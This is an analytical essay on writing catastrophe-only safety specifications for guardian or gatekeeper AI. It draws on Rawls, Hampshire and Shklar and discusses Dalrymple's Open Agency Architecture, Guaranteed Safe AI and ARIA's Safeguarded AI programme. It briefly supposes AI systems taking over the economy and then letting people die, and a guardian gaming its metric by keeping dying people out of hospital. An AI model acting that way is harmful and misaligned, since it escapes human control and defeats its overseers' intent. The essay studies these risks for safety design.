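# Rules for guardian AI based on near-universal agreement about which catastrophes to forbid

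## The argument for forbidding only what almost everyone condemns

A guardian AI is an AI system with authority to block or stop harmful actions by other AI systems or by people using them. Its safety specification is the written or formal statement of what it must prevent. For example, a household uses an AI agent to pay its bills, and the bank runs another system that holds any payment above $5,000 to a new recipient until a person confirms it. The bank's system is a guardian, and the $5,000 rule is its safety specification. Someone at the bank chose that figure and also decided to guard against lost money rather than other harms, such as embarrassing emails.

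Larger proposals aim to prevent disasters such as an engineered epidemic, a long failure of the power grid, or human extinction. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme to prove mathematically that an AI system meets its specification, depends on someone writing down what must never happen. So does the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a diplomatic campaign for international prohibitions on AI's most dangerous uses.

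A guardian's specification may be written by officials, engineers, a company or a treaty conference. When an ordinary rule produces an absurd result, a police officer can decline to apply it, and a court can reinterpret it later. A guardian that acts within milliseconds, in many places at once, leaves little room for either. If the writers put a disputed moral view into the specification, everyone within the guardian's reach lives under it, including people who had no say. The writers' discretion, meaning the range of choices that agreement leaves open and they settle by their own judgement, is therefore a kind of political power.

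One response is a catastrophe-only rule, which forbids a short list of outcomes that nearly everyone condemns and leaves everything else alone. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a Confucian may disagree about euthanasia, property and the family, but none of them wants anyone to release smallpox. If the list includes only outcomes like that, perhaps it hardly matters who wrote it.

### Agreement from different starting points

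The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) gave the best-known account of such agreement in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) and developed it in his book *Political Liberalism* (1993). People have an overlapping consensus when they reach the same principles from different moral or religious views.

Rawls started from what he called the fact of pluralism, that free institutions produce lasting differences over religion, philosophy and the purpose of life. Only the oppressive use of state power could hold a whole society to one doctrine. But people can reach the same principles from different premises, and Rawls compared these shared principles to theorems at which their doctrines intersect. In his model case, a religious believer supports the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill supports them as part of a general philosophy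 of autonomy or individuality. Someone else has no wider theory but finds that these political values normally outweigh whatever opposes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls* describes the shared part as a "module" that fits into many worldviews. Its example is the right to religious freedom, which the Second Vatican Council derived from the dignity of the human person, as known through revelation and reason. An atheist can accept the same right without that reasoning.

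Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which he called a *modus vivendi*. Two hostile states keep a treaty only because neither would gain by breaking it, and each is ready to break it if circumstances change. Rawls's historical example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so toleration could last only while neither side was strong enough to do without it. The test for telling the two arrangements apart is whether people would still support the principle if their own side became dominant.

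That test matters a good deal for guardian AI. Suppose two rival states let a guardian block attacks on each other's power grids, and each agrees only because it fears the other's hackers. If one state gains control of the guardian or builds a better one, it loses its reason to comply. The agreement would survive that change if it were among people who thought it wrong to cut the power to a hospital, even when their own side did it. Building a guardian is itself a large shift in power, so a catastrophe-only rule needs agreement based on moral conviction, or some other protection against whoever ends up strongest.

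Rawls's consensus, however, includes only reasonable doctrines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasonable citizens will propose and keep to terms that others can accept, provided the others do the same. They also recognise that conscientious people reach different answers to the deepest questions, so they will not force their own answers on others. A sect that hopes to bring about the end of the world therefore does not count against the claim that nearly everyone condemns human extinction. This seems sensible, but it changes "nearly everyone" to mean everyone whose view is judged reasonable, which requires drawing a line between reasonable and unreasonable views.

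Rawls sought agreement on the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy and left relations between states for a later step. (On that subject he accepted Kant's view that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or a scene of constant civil war, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single guardian with authority everywhere.) He doubted that utilitarians could join even the domestic consensus, because nothing in their theory rules out restricting some people's liberties to raise total welfare. A ban on mass killing can get wider support because it requires people to agree on much less. Utilitarians can accept it, and so can monarchies and one-party states that would never accept Rawls's principles of justice.

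The drawback of a bare list is that it lacks shared rules for assessing evidence, which Rawls thought indispensable. Without them, people who share principles have no agreed way to tell whether anyone has broken those principles, and Rawls wrote that their agreement on justice is then "worthless". He proposed to rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. An estimate of how likely a new AI system is to help someone build a weapon fits neither description very well.

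In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest arrangement, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a result without settling the reasons for it. They may agree to protect an endangered species, for instance, some out of duty to nature and others because the species might yield a medicine. Sunstein saw that people can also agree on an abstract principle and disagree about how it applies, as when people who all hold that murder is wrong divide over abortion. Defenders of a catastrophe-only rule have the first kind of agreement in mind, a concrete result with the reasons left open. But if "catastrophe" is an abstraction like "murder", people who agree to forbid catastrophes will still disagree about what counts as one.

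### Great evils and how people rank them

One reason to expect moral views to meet at catastrophes is an older idea that people recognise great evils more readily than they agree about the good. The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire came to this idea partly through his work in British intelligence during the Second World War. Abramovich (2019) recounts in *Conflict or Avoiding Evil* that Hampshire interrogated senior SS officials, among them Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who shared responsibility for the Final Solution. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1996), Hampshire listed evils that "scarcely vary from culture to culture": massacre, starvation, imprisonment, torture, death and mutilation in war, tyranny and humiliation. He argued that people put averting these evils above everything else, or almost everything else, however much their conceptions of the good differ. In *Innocence and Experience* (1989),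 as quoted by Abramovich, he wrote of a "bare minimum" of morality, entirely negative, without which no more ambitious morality can survive in practice.

A defender of the catastrophe-only rule can borrow the list, though Hampshire himself drew a different conclusion from it. He expected conflict over justice and the good to continue forever, both within societies and within individual minds. He thought people could instead share fair procedures, above all the practice of hearing the other side before deciding. On disarmament, he wanted institutions and recognised procedures to come before declarations of universal principles, with a kind of case law developing step by step through the negotiations. He also said that "incompatible conceptions of evil" would be a more realistic name for moral values than incompatible conceptions of the good, because a moral outlook is usually best defined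 by what it prohibits. So people agree on a core of evils and disagree about the rest. A rule that forbids only massacre and starvation is fairly likely to have near-universal support, but each further item makes that support less certain.

Even prohibitions that almost everyone accepts can conflict. Hampshire's list includes both massacre and tyranny but does not rank them. A guardian that prevented massacres by watching everyone all the time might bring about tyranny.

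Judith Shklar (1928–1992), a political theorist at Harvard, built a version of liberalism on this negative starting point and called it the liberalism of fear. Kaufmann, in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, quotes her 1989 essay of that name, in which she argues that politics should begin from a greatest evil, which "all of us know and would avoid if only we could". For Shklar this evil was cruelty and the fear it inspires. She traced the possibility of cruelty to the unequal power in every political order and looked to the rule of law to restrain it. Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, likewise reads her as chiefly concerned with the cruelty that arises where institutions set the powerful over the weak.

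Shklar considered cruelty the greatest evil, and defined it as the wilful infliction of physical pain on a weaker being in order to cause anguish and fear. Cruelty only partly overlaps with catastrophe, so a list of forbidden outcomes drawn up by death toll would include an accidental laboratory leak that could kill a hundred million people, though it involves no cruelty, and would leave out the torture of a single prisoner. The guardian itself is also an extreme case of unequal power, and someone who took Shklar's view would want to know who can restrain it at least as much as what it forbids.

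Shklar's earlier essay *Putting Cruelty First* (1982) raises a harder problem. Most people might agree about right and wrong and still differ enormously in how they rank the vices, and she thought the ranking mattered far more. She took this from the objection of a Roman Catholic friend, a gentle man and a defender of political freedom, who asked with some irritation why liberals had to bring everything down to cruelty. He thought cruelty a dreadful vice but not the worst one, because for a believer a sin is an offence against God, and pride, the rejection of God, comes before all others. In Shklar's view, putting cruelty first was already controversial, at odds with both religion and politics.

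The same is true of "catastrophe" as of "cruelty". Everybody condemns a deadly epidemic, but a rule that lets a guardian override privacy, national borders and religious duty to prevent one also ranks preventing it above those things. Universal condemnation of epidemics is not enough to establish that ranking.

A defender can reply that almost everyone also agrees on how to rank extreme outcomes against other concerns. Hardly anyone believes that the privacy of a parcel outweighs ten million lives. The reply seems right when the harm is certain and preventing it requires little sacrifice, but this is much less obvious when the guardian closes a thousand laboratories to remove a one in ten thousand risk of an epidemic. People who condemn the epidemic equally in both cases may accept opening the parcel but not closing the laboratories.

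### Shared principles or negotiated norms

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought the idea of overlapping consensus into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Designers who follow this approach can put off deciding which moral theory is true and look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can each accept for their own reasons. A rule that forbids only catastrophes applies this approach to the cases where agreement looks easiest to reach.

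In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues start instead from the premise that disagreement is permanent. Most of them also work at Google DeepMind, though they wrote in their own name. They reject the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at the same beliefs and values, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of society as a patchwork quilt, whose stitches are courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. People can follow a rule without approving of it. They may accept a judge's ruling because they respect the court, or because the state will enforce it, as the US government enforced desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*. They may also follow a rule because it benefits them or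 because they are used to it.

Like Leibo and colleagues, Rawls gave up on convergence about religion and the good life, so he is not quite their target. But he thought a stable society still needs a shared moral core, whereas they think societies manage without one, on arrangements that Rawls would often have classed as a *modus vivendi*. If people regularly live by rules they privately reject, as Leibo and colleagues hold, a long list of signatures under a treaty is weak evidence of an overlapping consensus, because each government may have signed for reasons that will not last.

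They also argue that "prevent human extinction" is easy to agree with as a slogan, but that making it specific enough to act on requires choices that reflect particular values, such as which near-term sacrifices are acceptable and which aspects of human life are essential to preserve. They add that many cultures place sacred values above survival. Their argument draws on the political theorist Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, the detailed code of a particular community, and "thin" morality, the abstract principles that may hold across communities, such as preventing harm. In their view, anyone who tries to write a neutral, thin rule for AI unknowingly brings in assumptions from their own thick morality.

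*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument against constitutional AI, a method that trains models on written principles. Someone or something still has to apply the principles to particular cases, which means weighing values that may have no common measure.

These objections seem right about wording, but they go too far if they imply that every rule is equally partisan. Leibo and colleagues allow that plural societies often rely on widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, even though people built those condemnations at a particular time and still dispute how to apply them. A ban on releasing smallpox surely carries fewer disputed assumptions than a ban on blasphemy. It is still unclear how much the people who write the smallpox ban decide for everyone else, and whether anyone can see them doing it. The pluralist tradition values that visibility for its own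 sake. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) finds that Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls were all committed to keeping real conflicts of value in view during deliberation. People who settle such a conflict inside a technical definition remove it from view, even if they settle it well.

### The argument and the five choices

Set out in steps, the case for a catastrophe-only rule is this:

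1. Nearly every moral, religious and political standpoint condemns certain outcomes, such as human extinction or the deliberate killing of millions.
2. A rule that forbids only those outcomes needs no ranking of the other things people value.
3. Authors have significant discretion only where they must rank values that people dispute.
4. So the authors of a catastrophe-only rule have little to decide.

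Hampshire's list gives good support to the claim about near-universal condemnation, at least for the clearest cases. Shklar's Catholic friend is a problem for the claim that no ranking is needed, because a guardian that may override other values must rank catastrophe above them. The claim about where discretion comes from is the weakest, and it usually goes unstated. Two people with identical values could write very different specifications because one trusts a risk forecast and the other does not. Rawls's point about rules of evidence applies here.

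Still, compare the alternatives. Authors who told a guardian to promote human flourishing, or to enforce justice, would have to settle almost every question in moral philosophy. A catastrophe-only rule plainly leaves its authors less to decide than that. Whether it leaves them so little that their identity stops mattering is a much stronger claim. It depends on five choices that any such rule has to fix, either openly or by default:

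- Which outcomes the rule forbids: authors who list mass death must decide whether a permanent worldwide dictatorship that kills nobody belongs on the list as well.
- The size threshold, or how much death, injury or damage an event must involve to count as a catastrophe: an explosion that kills 2,000 people is a catastrophe if the line is 1,000 deaths and falls outside the rule if the line is a million.
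- The probability trigger, or how likely a catastrophe must be before the guardian acts: a virology experiment with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of starting a pandemic goes ahead under a trigger of one in a hundred and stops under a trigger of one in a million.
- The attribution rule, which fixes whose acts count and what causal link to the harm is needed: if a chatbot explains some microbiology to a student, and a stranger later uses the student's notes in an attack, the authors must have decided whether the chatbot's answer was a forbidden act.
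- The enforcement scope, meaning the places, people and activities the guardian may inspect or stop: to find a weapon in a private garage, it might have to read messages in a country whose government never agreed to the rule.

These choices depend on one another. Suppose the size threshold is ten million deaths and the probability trigger is one in a million. The guardian must then stop an activity whose expected toll is ten deaths, the product of the two numbers. Many ordinary activities that no one proposes to ban kill more people than that every year. People who all condemn the ten million deaths would still disagree about this rule. Some would accept it, reasoning that a society can recover from scattered accidents but may not recover from ten million deaths at once. Others would reject it, especially if enforcing it meant inspecting every laboratory and every home.

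## Writing "no catastrophe" in formal terms: the Open Agency Architecture

A computer that checks proofs needs a complete definition of "catastrophe", whereas a text in English can leave part of the meaning to the reader. A formal specification therefore shows better than most texts how much anyone defining the word has to decide.

In December 2022, David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, published a plan for such a specification, the Open Agency Architecture. People and AI systems would first build a detailed mathematical model of the world. Language models would then help people state what they want in the model's formal language. A very capable AI, kept cut off from the outside world, would search for plans, and its operators would use only those that cover a fixed period and provably meet the safety criteria. Most of the criteria would be prohibitions. Dalrymple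 also allowed a few limited constructive tasks, such as supplying clean water, and whatever actions would end the "acute risk period", the years in which some new AI system might kill everyone.

The plan deliberately leaves out most human values. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Dalrymple considers this much harder than preventing extinction and would postpone it. If an AI could reliably prevent disaster, people would have time to work on the rest.

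### The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis

The plan depends on what Dalrymple calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, the conjecture that a set of prohibitions is enough to keep humanity safe. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions rather than goals.

Let τ stand for a trajectory, one complete history of the modelled world over a fixed period. A feature f gives each trajectory a number in the range (−∞, 0], so 0 is the best possible score and anything worse is negative. For example, a feature might be minus the number of people killed by engineered pathogens. It equals 0 in a history with no such deaths and −5,000 in a history with 5,000. According to the hypothesis there are features f₁, …, fₙ, all of which a human being can understand, that meet two conditions:

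- If f₁(τ), …, fₙ(τ) are all near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- Technology within the reach of science can, with high probability, bring all the features to 0.

The feasibility condition rules out trivial answers, such as a feature that counts working computers. Holding that count at 0 would probably keep everyone safe from AI, but nobody could do it.

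The ceiling at 0 also matters because the AI has nothing left to gain once every feature reaches it. An AI that maximises happiness, by contrast, can always look for a little more, and may do something terrible to get it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) later made it a general requirement that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising.

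Dalrymple's analogy is that a person who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The analogy is a good one, and it also shows where discretion remains, because somebody had to choose 80 and decide how much hearing loss to accept. Dalrymple was hopeful about finding criteria that would hold for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. Relying on a partial specification for decades would be riskier, because the AI would have great influence over the world all that time.

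He also placed the prohibitions on a logical scale:

All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

Each arrow means "implies", and Q is a property of trajectories. Any trajectory that honours everything idealised humanity would endorse also has Q, and in any trajectory with Q, nobody kills everyone. Q therefore requires less than the whole of ethics but more than that someone survives. Dalrymple thought it quite plausible that some natural property lies in the "vast moral gulf" between those two requirements.

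This is close to an overlapping consensus written in symbols, except that Rawls started from people's actual doctrines, whereas the left end of the chain rests on the assumption that idealised human judgement yields one set of principles. Leibo and colleagues deny that assumption. A defender could drop it and require that Q follow from each person's idealised values separately, but that makes Q harder to find.

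The chain narrows the options for Q but doesn't determine which one to use. Even if a suitable Q exists, there may be thousands of them. "No AI kills more than a thousand people" and "no AI kills or permanently enslaves more than a thousand people" both seem to fit in the gulf, but only the second forbids a worldwide dictatorship that kills nobody.

### Boundaries

Dalrymple's candidate for Q comes from work on boundaries by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. A boundary is whatever separates the inside of a living thing or an organisation from its surroundings. Many wrongs that seem unrelated, such as stabbing, poisoning and brainwashing, involve crossing a boundary without permission.

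He hoped that boundaries are a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it matches real structure in the world. If he is right, the people who write a boundary rule would be discovering the line between permitted and forbidden acts. That would be the best answer to the charge that they had imposed their own values.

The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, an idea from statistics. Divide the variables in a model into an inside, an outside and a blanket between them. The blanket qualifies if, once its state is known, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other:

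P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Someone who knows the temperature of every wall, window and vent in a bedroom learns nothing more about the room's temperature by checking the weather, because the weather affects the room only through those surfaces, which form its blanket. A person's blanket is roughly her skin, senses and muscles. Other people normally influence what happens inside it by talking to her, and she decides how to respond. A bullet breaks this pattern by acting directly on her organs.

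Under this scheme, a guardian could protect people from violence and pandemics, because bullets and viruses come from outside a person's boundary. It probably could not protect them from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary and the guardian would have to cross it to remove the tumour. Dalrymple saw this limit as a sign of how little ethics the scheme needs.

The scheme sorts disasters by the route the harm takes rather than by their size, which makes it an attribution rule. It leaves out cancer, for example, which kills about ten million people a year. But the route is not always clear. Asbestos fibres and papillomavirus enter the body from outside and cause tumours years later. The scheme would have to specify whether an asbestos factory violates its neighbours' boundaries, and how much exposure counts.

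They must also decide whose boundaries matter. Dalrymple wanted the guardian to respect boundaries at various levels of the world-model, and cells, people, families, firms and countries all have them. Mathematical methods can find a blanket at each level but cannot rank the levels, and boundaries at different levels can conflict. If a father beats his child, a rescuer protects the child's boundary by breaking through the family's. A guardian could inspect a laboratory in a state that refused entry if it put individuals' boundaries first, but not if it put national boundaries first.

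### The night watchman

If one person fences off all the farmland and the others starve, no boundary has been violated, because nothing has entered the bodies of the starving. Dalrymple addressed this gap when he sketched a "night-watchman singleton", the institution he would like to see after the acute risk period. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single agency that makes the highest-level decisions in the world. A night-watchman state protects people from violence and does little else.

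This guardian, or night watchman, would give its citizens only a basic level of security. Everyone could then own a powerful AI, because the night watchman would stop those AIs from going to war. Dalrymple admitted that one failure of the night watchman could lose everything.

He gave it a utility function, the number it tries to make as high as possible. Each citizen i has a boundary score bᵢ, which is 0 if nobody violates her boundaries and negative otherwise. She also has a resource score rᵢ, which is 0 if she has baseline access to natural resources and negative if she falls short. On the plainest reading, the utility is the lowest score that any citizen has on either count:

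U = minimum over all citizens i of min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

The resource score amounts to a theory of distribution. Suppose an island of 100 hectares has ten inhabitants, one of whom owns 91 hectares while the others own one each. If the baseline is enough land to live on, and one hectare meets it, everybody scores 0 and the guardian does nothing. If the baseline is an equal share, nine people are each nine hectares short and the guardian must ensure that land is redistributed. Robert Nozick, the American philosopher most closely associated with the night-watchman state, held that taxing some people to help others violates their rights. Left-libertarians hold that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. The guardian's designers must take a side in this dispute before it can compute rᵢ.

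Someone also has to decide who counts as a "citizen", because Dalrymple's citizens may include AIs. If every copy of an AI counts, a company that runs a million copies could claim a million shares of the baseline.

Taking the minimum is a moral choice in its own right. Suppose there are 1,000 citizens and three available policies:

| Policy | Scores | Minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One citizen −3, the rest 0 | −3 | −3 |
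| B | Every citizen −2 | −2 | −2,000 |
| C | Every citizen −3 | −3 | −3,000 |

The guardian chooses B over A, accepting a moderate violation of everyone's boundaries to spare one person a slightly worse one. This resembles Rawls's difference principle, which judges economic inequalities by how the worst-off group fares, though Rawls never meant it as a rule for individual acts. A utilitarian who equally condemns every violation in the table would add up the scores and choose A.

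Policy C exposes a more serious defect. The guardian is indifferent between A and C because only the lowest score counts. Suppose that murder scores −10, the worst possible value, and that the guardian cannot prevent one murder. Every plan then scores −10, including one in which everyone dies, so the formula gives the guardian no reason to prevent extinction. The standard repair, leximin, compares the worst-off citizens, then the next worst-off, and so on until the policies differ. That breaks the tie between A and C, but the guardian still prefers B to A, a preference that rests on a disputed theory of justice. Dalrymple sketched the formula in a few lines on social media and never presented it as a finished specification.

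Critics have focused on the boundaries. One pointed out that good people, such as surgeons, cross boundaries all the time. A defender replied that surgery doesn't violate a patient's boundaries if the patient consents, but granted that consent does not excuse every crossing. The same critic asked about killing Hitler in 1940, which most people would approve of. The defender suggested a rule that minimises violations overall, but conceded that this comes close to utilitarianism, which the appeal to boundaries was supposed to avoid. Dalrymple thought that a night watchman should perhaps defend everyone's boundaries, including those of aggressors.

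In the critic's best case, AI systems take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, though the AI systems have crossed no boundary. The defender answered that an AI which had promised to support people and then stopped would be stealing from them. This answer works only if the AI made such a promise. Dalrymple's resource score does not clearly help, because it covers natural resources, and these people would die from a lack of working pumps and power stations. The critic concluded that no finite list of prohibitions could guarantee survival. Dalrymple's short horizon partly answers this, since people are unlikely to forget how to run an economy in a few weeks, but it does not support a permanent night watchman.

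### The parts of a guarantee

In 2024 Dalrymple and sixteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a wider family of methods called Guaranteed Safe AI. Each method has three parts. A world model predicts what will happen if the AI takes a given action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

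One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. For each order, the system checks that the risk of a harmful application is below a fixed bound. This is a small-scale version of a catastrophe-only rule, with the bound as its probability trigger.

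Any such guarantee holds only as far as the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 98% over three weeks, 69% over a year and under 3% over ten years, which supports Dalrymple's preference for short periods.

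Sceptics say that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate prediction is possible. This last reply seems weaker, because such an AI needs to predict only the parts of the world that matter to its own plan, while a guardian has to predict the parts that matter to any plan the AI might choose.

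Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column below, added to their scale for this report, lists who would settle a disputed case.

| Level | Safety specification | Who settles disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | The judges |
| 2 | Ordinary language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | The AI |
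| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | The people who write the rules |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Whoever trains the networks |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The auditors |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | The people who write the rules |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | The people who write the rules, on every subject |

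Constitutional AI is roughly at level 2. A lock that stops a DNA synthesizer from making smallpox is at level 3, and few people would dispute its terms. A general ban on violating human boundaries needs at least level 4, because someone has to teach the system what a person is and what counts as a violation. At higher levels, the people who write the rule in advance have more of the discretion that judges would otherwise use case by case.

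Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate, meaning that people sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed. Their example is a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. People writing a specification can substitute something measurable, but then they run into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target. For instance, a guardian that has to keep hospital deaths below some number can succeed by keeping dying people out of hospital.

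Formal definitions of harm often compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of limiting the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. This test is reasonable for a machine that runs a power grid, but it doesn't require a guardian to stop harm caused by others. A guardian that watches terrorists release a virus and does nothing passes the test, because its behaviour is compared with doing nothing. A guardian's specification would need a separate duty to intervene and a definition of how strong that duty is.

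The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal methods help here, because outsiders can read a concrete specification and challenge its assumptions, as regulators already do in other safety-critical industries. Rival states could also check a proof without trusting each other. Letting outsiders challenge the specification answers the worry that engineers will hide moral choices in technical definitions, as long as the public has help from people who can read the mathematics. But because the definition says only "ideally", a system could count as guaranteed safe without any collective deliberation.

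### What happened to the deliberation

A British programme called Safeguarded AI set out to organise that deliberation. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, gave Dalrymple £59 million for it. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks whether other AI systems will stay within agreed limits. In his original thesis for the programme, Dalrymple warned that a method for making AI obey any specification carries a substantial risk that the specifications will not be adequately informed by everyone they affect. He therefore included a strand of social research to have diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risks and to develop procedures for deciding whether each new system should go ahead.

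ARIA's call for proposals for this strand, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA asked for better ways to run public deliberation and for "bargaining solutions", mathematical methods of reaching a compromise between people whose goals and attitudes to risk cannot be reconciled. It planned another £1 million for a later phase on the effects on society, with a call expected around late 2026. The two sums make up about 7% of the programme's budget.

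ARIA also wanted ways to elicit societal risk curves, which regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use. Such a curve sets the highest tolerable frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people, so it combines a size threshold and a probability trigger in one line. If people agree to tolerate an accident with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years, and F falls in proportion to N, they will tolerate one with ten million deaths once in a billion years. If they are especially averse to large disasters and F falls with the square of N, the limit becomes once in a million billion years, which is a million times stricter. People can draw on some experience of accidents that kill ten when they deliberate about the first limit, but they have almost no experience to help them decide how steep the curve should be.

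ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for the strand lists six funded teams. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation worked on deliberative specifications, and Markus Brill of the University of Warwick worked on combining people's safety preferences. The others studied law-following AI, better formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without exposing private data.

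ARIA then changed the programme's direction and stopped the selection for an £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a dedicated team to develop machine-learning abilities that would soon arrive anyway. The award would have gone to a single organisation, and the original thesis called for a diverse board to control what that organisation published and released. The social researchers were supposed to design decision-making procedures that the organisation could write into its bylaws, so the cancellation left their work without its most obvious user.

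Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical proof. The new version keeps the social strand, including its deliberation and bargaining, but drops the decisions on whether to go ahead with new systems. If the strand succeeds, Ammann writes, specifications will reflect something "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

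ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now describes a focus on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure. In December 2026 the programme's funding page invited proposals only for cybersecurity, listed the call for social research as archived, and had no call for the later phase. This shows how easily work on public deliberation about catastrophe can lose its purpose when engineering plans change. ARIA could switch to secure software partly because hardly anyone objects to it, and proving a firewall correct requires no public agreement about acceptable deaths. The switch doesn't show that public deliberation fails, because nobody has yet tried it on a working gatekeeper.

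### Counting what people must agree on

A mathematical argument also supports short lists. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree. In the model, N agents discuss M objectives, each of which is a function that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of each function differ by no more than ε, with a probability of failure no greater than δ.

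Nayebi makes generous assumptions for the main results. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and send messages without errors. There are finitely many states, and each agent knows how the others' information is structured at the start. Even so, there are cases in which any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. To prove this, Nayebi gives every agent a private number and asks them all to estimate a scaled sum of the numbers. Any two agents need about log(1/ε) bits to learn enough about each other's number. Nayebi counts this cost for every pair of agents, which gives the factor N², and repeats it for M separate objectives.

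With ten agents and ε of 0.01, five objectives take about 3,300 bits, leaving out constants, and five thousand take 3.3 million. The result therefore favours a catastrophe-only rule over a complete account of human values. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi stresses that no amount of rationality or computing power removes this requirement when M or N is large enough, but is optimistic about small sets of values that almost everyone can share.

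The support for short lists is weaker than it looks. Even 3.3 million bits is less than a megabyte, so the amount of information becomes a serious problem only when the list is enormous, for instance when every possible state of the world needs its own objective. A short list may also contain more items than it seems to. Ten forbidden outcomes, each with a size threshold, a probability trigger, an attribution rule and an enforcement scope, require agreement on forty things.

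Shortening the list also doesn't reduce the number of states the world could be in. Nayebi also proved an upper bound, a number of messages that is always enough, and it grows with the number of possible states. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. A rule against catastrophe has to cover far more states than that, whereas a rule about one computer program may cover very few.

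The largest limitation of Nayebi's bound is that it measures how hard it is to agree only after everyone has accepted what the question is. Nayebi's agents have different information, but they all estimate the same functions. People who dispute whether a peaceful dictatorship is a catastrophe have different functions in mind, and exchanging evidence about the dictatorship may never bring them to agree.

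### A definition of catastrophe and its baseline

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) tries to define catastrophe. It points out that most theory compares an AI with the best possible one, and by that standard an AI that does some good and one that destroys the world are both merely suboptimal. Comparing with the worst possible outcome is no better, because the usual worry is an AI that is indifferent to people, and a malicious AI could do even more damage than that.

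They use two other reference points. The baseline value, V∅, is how well things go if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is how well things go if events have nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is the value of a history that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and comes from the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. An AI's performance V is η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if

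V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

When η is 0, anything no better than the baseline qualifies, while at 1 the AI has to eliminate the entire difference between the baseline and the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of that difference.

Their main illustration is the computer game *Minecraft*, in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player spends a long time building a city, and an AI then replaces it with a random arrangement of blocks. This would destroy everything the player had achieved, but the result would still be better than a city the player detests. For example, a player terrified of spiders would be worse off with a city where every building looks like a giant spider. Catastrophe, on this account, means undoing the benefits of human activity and other good conditions, such as breathable air.

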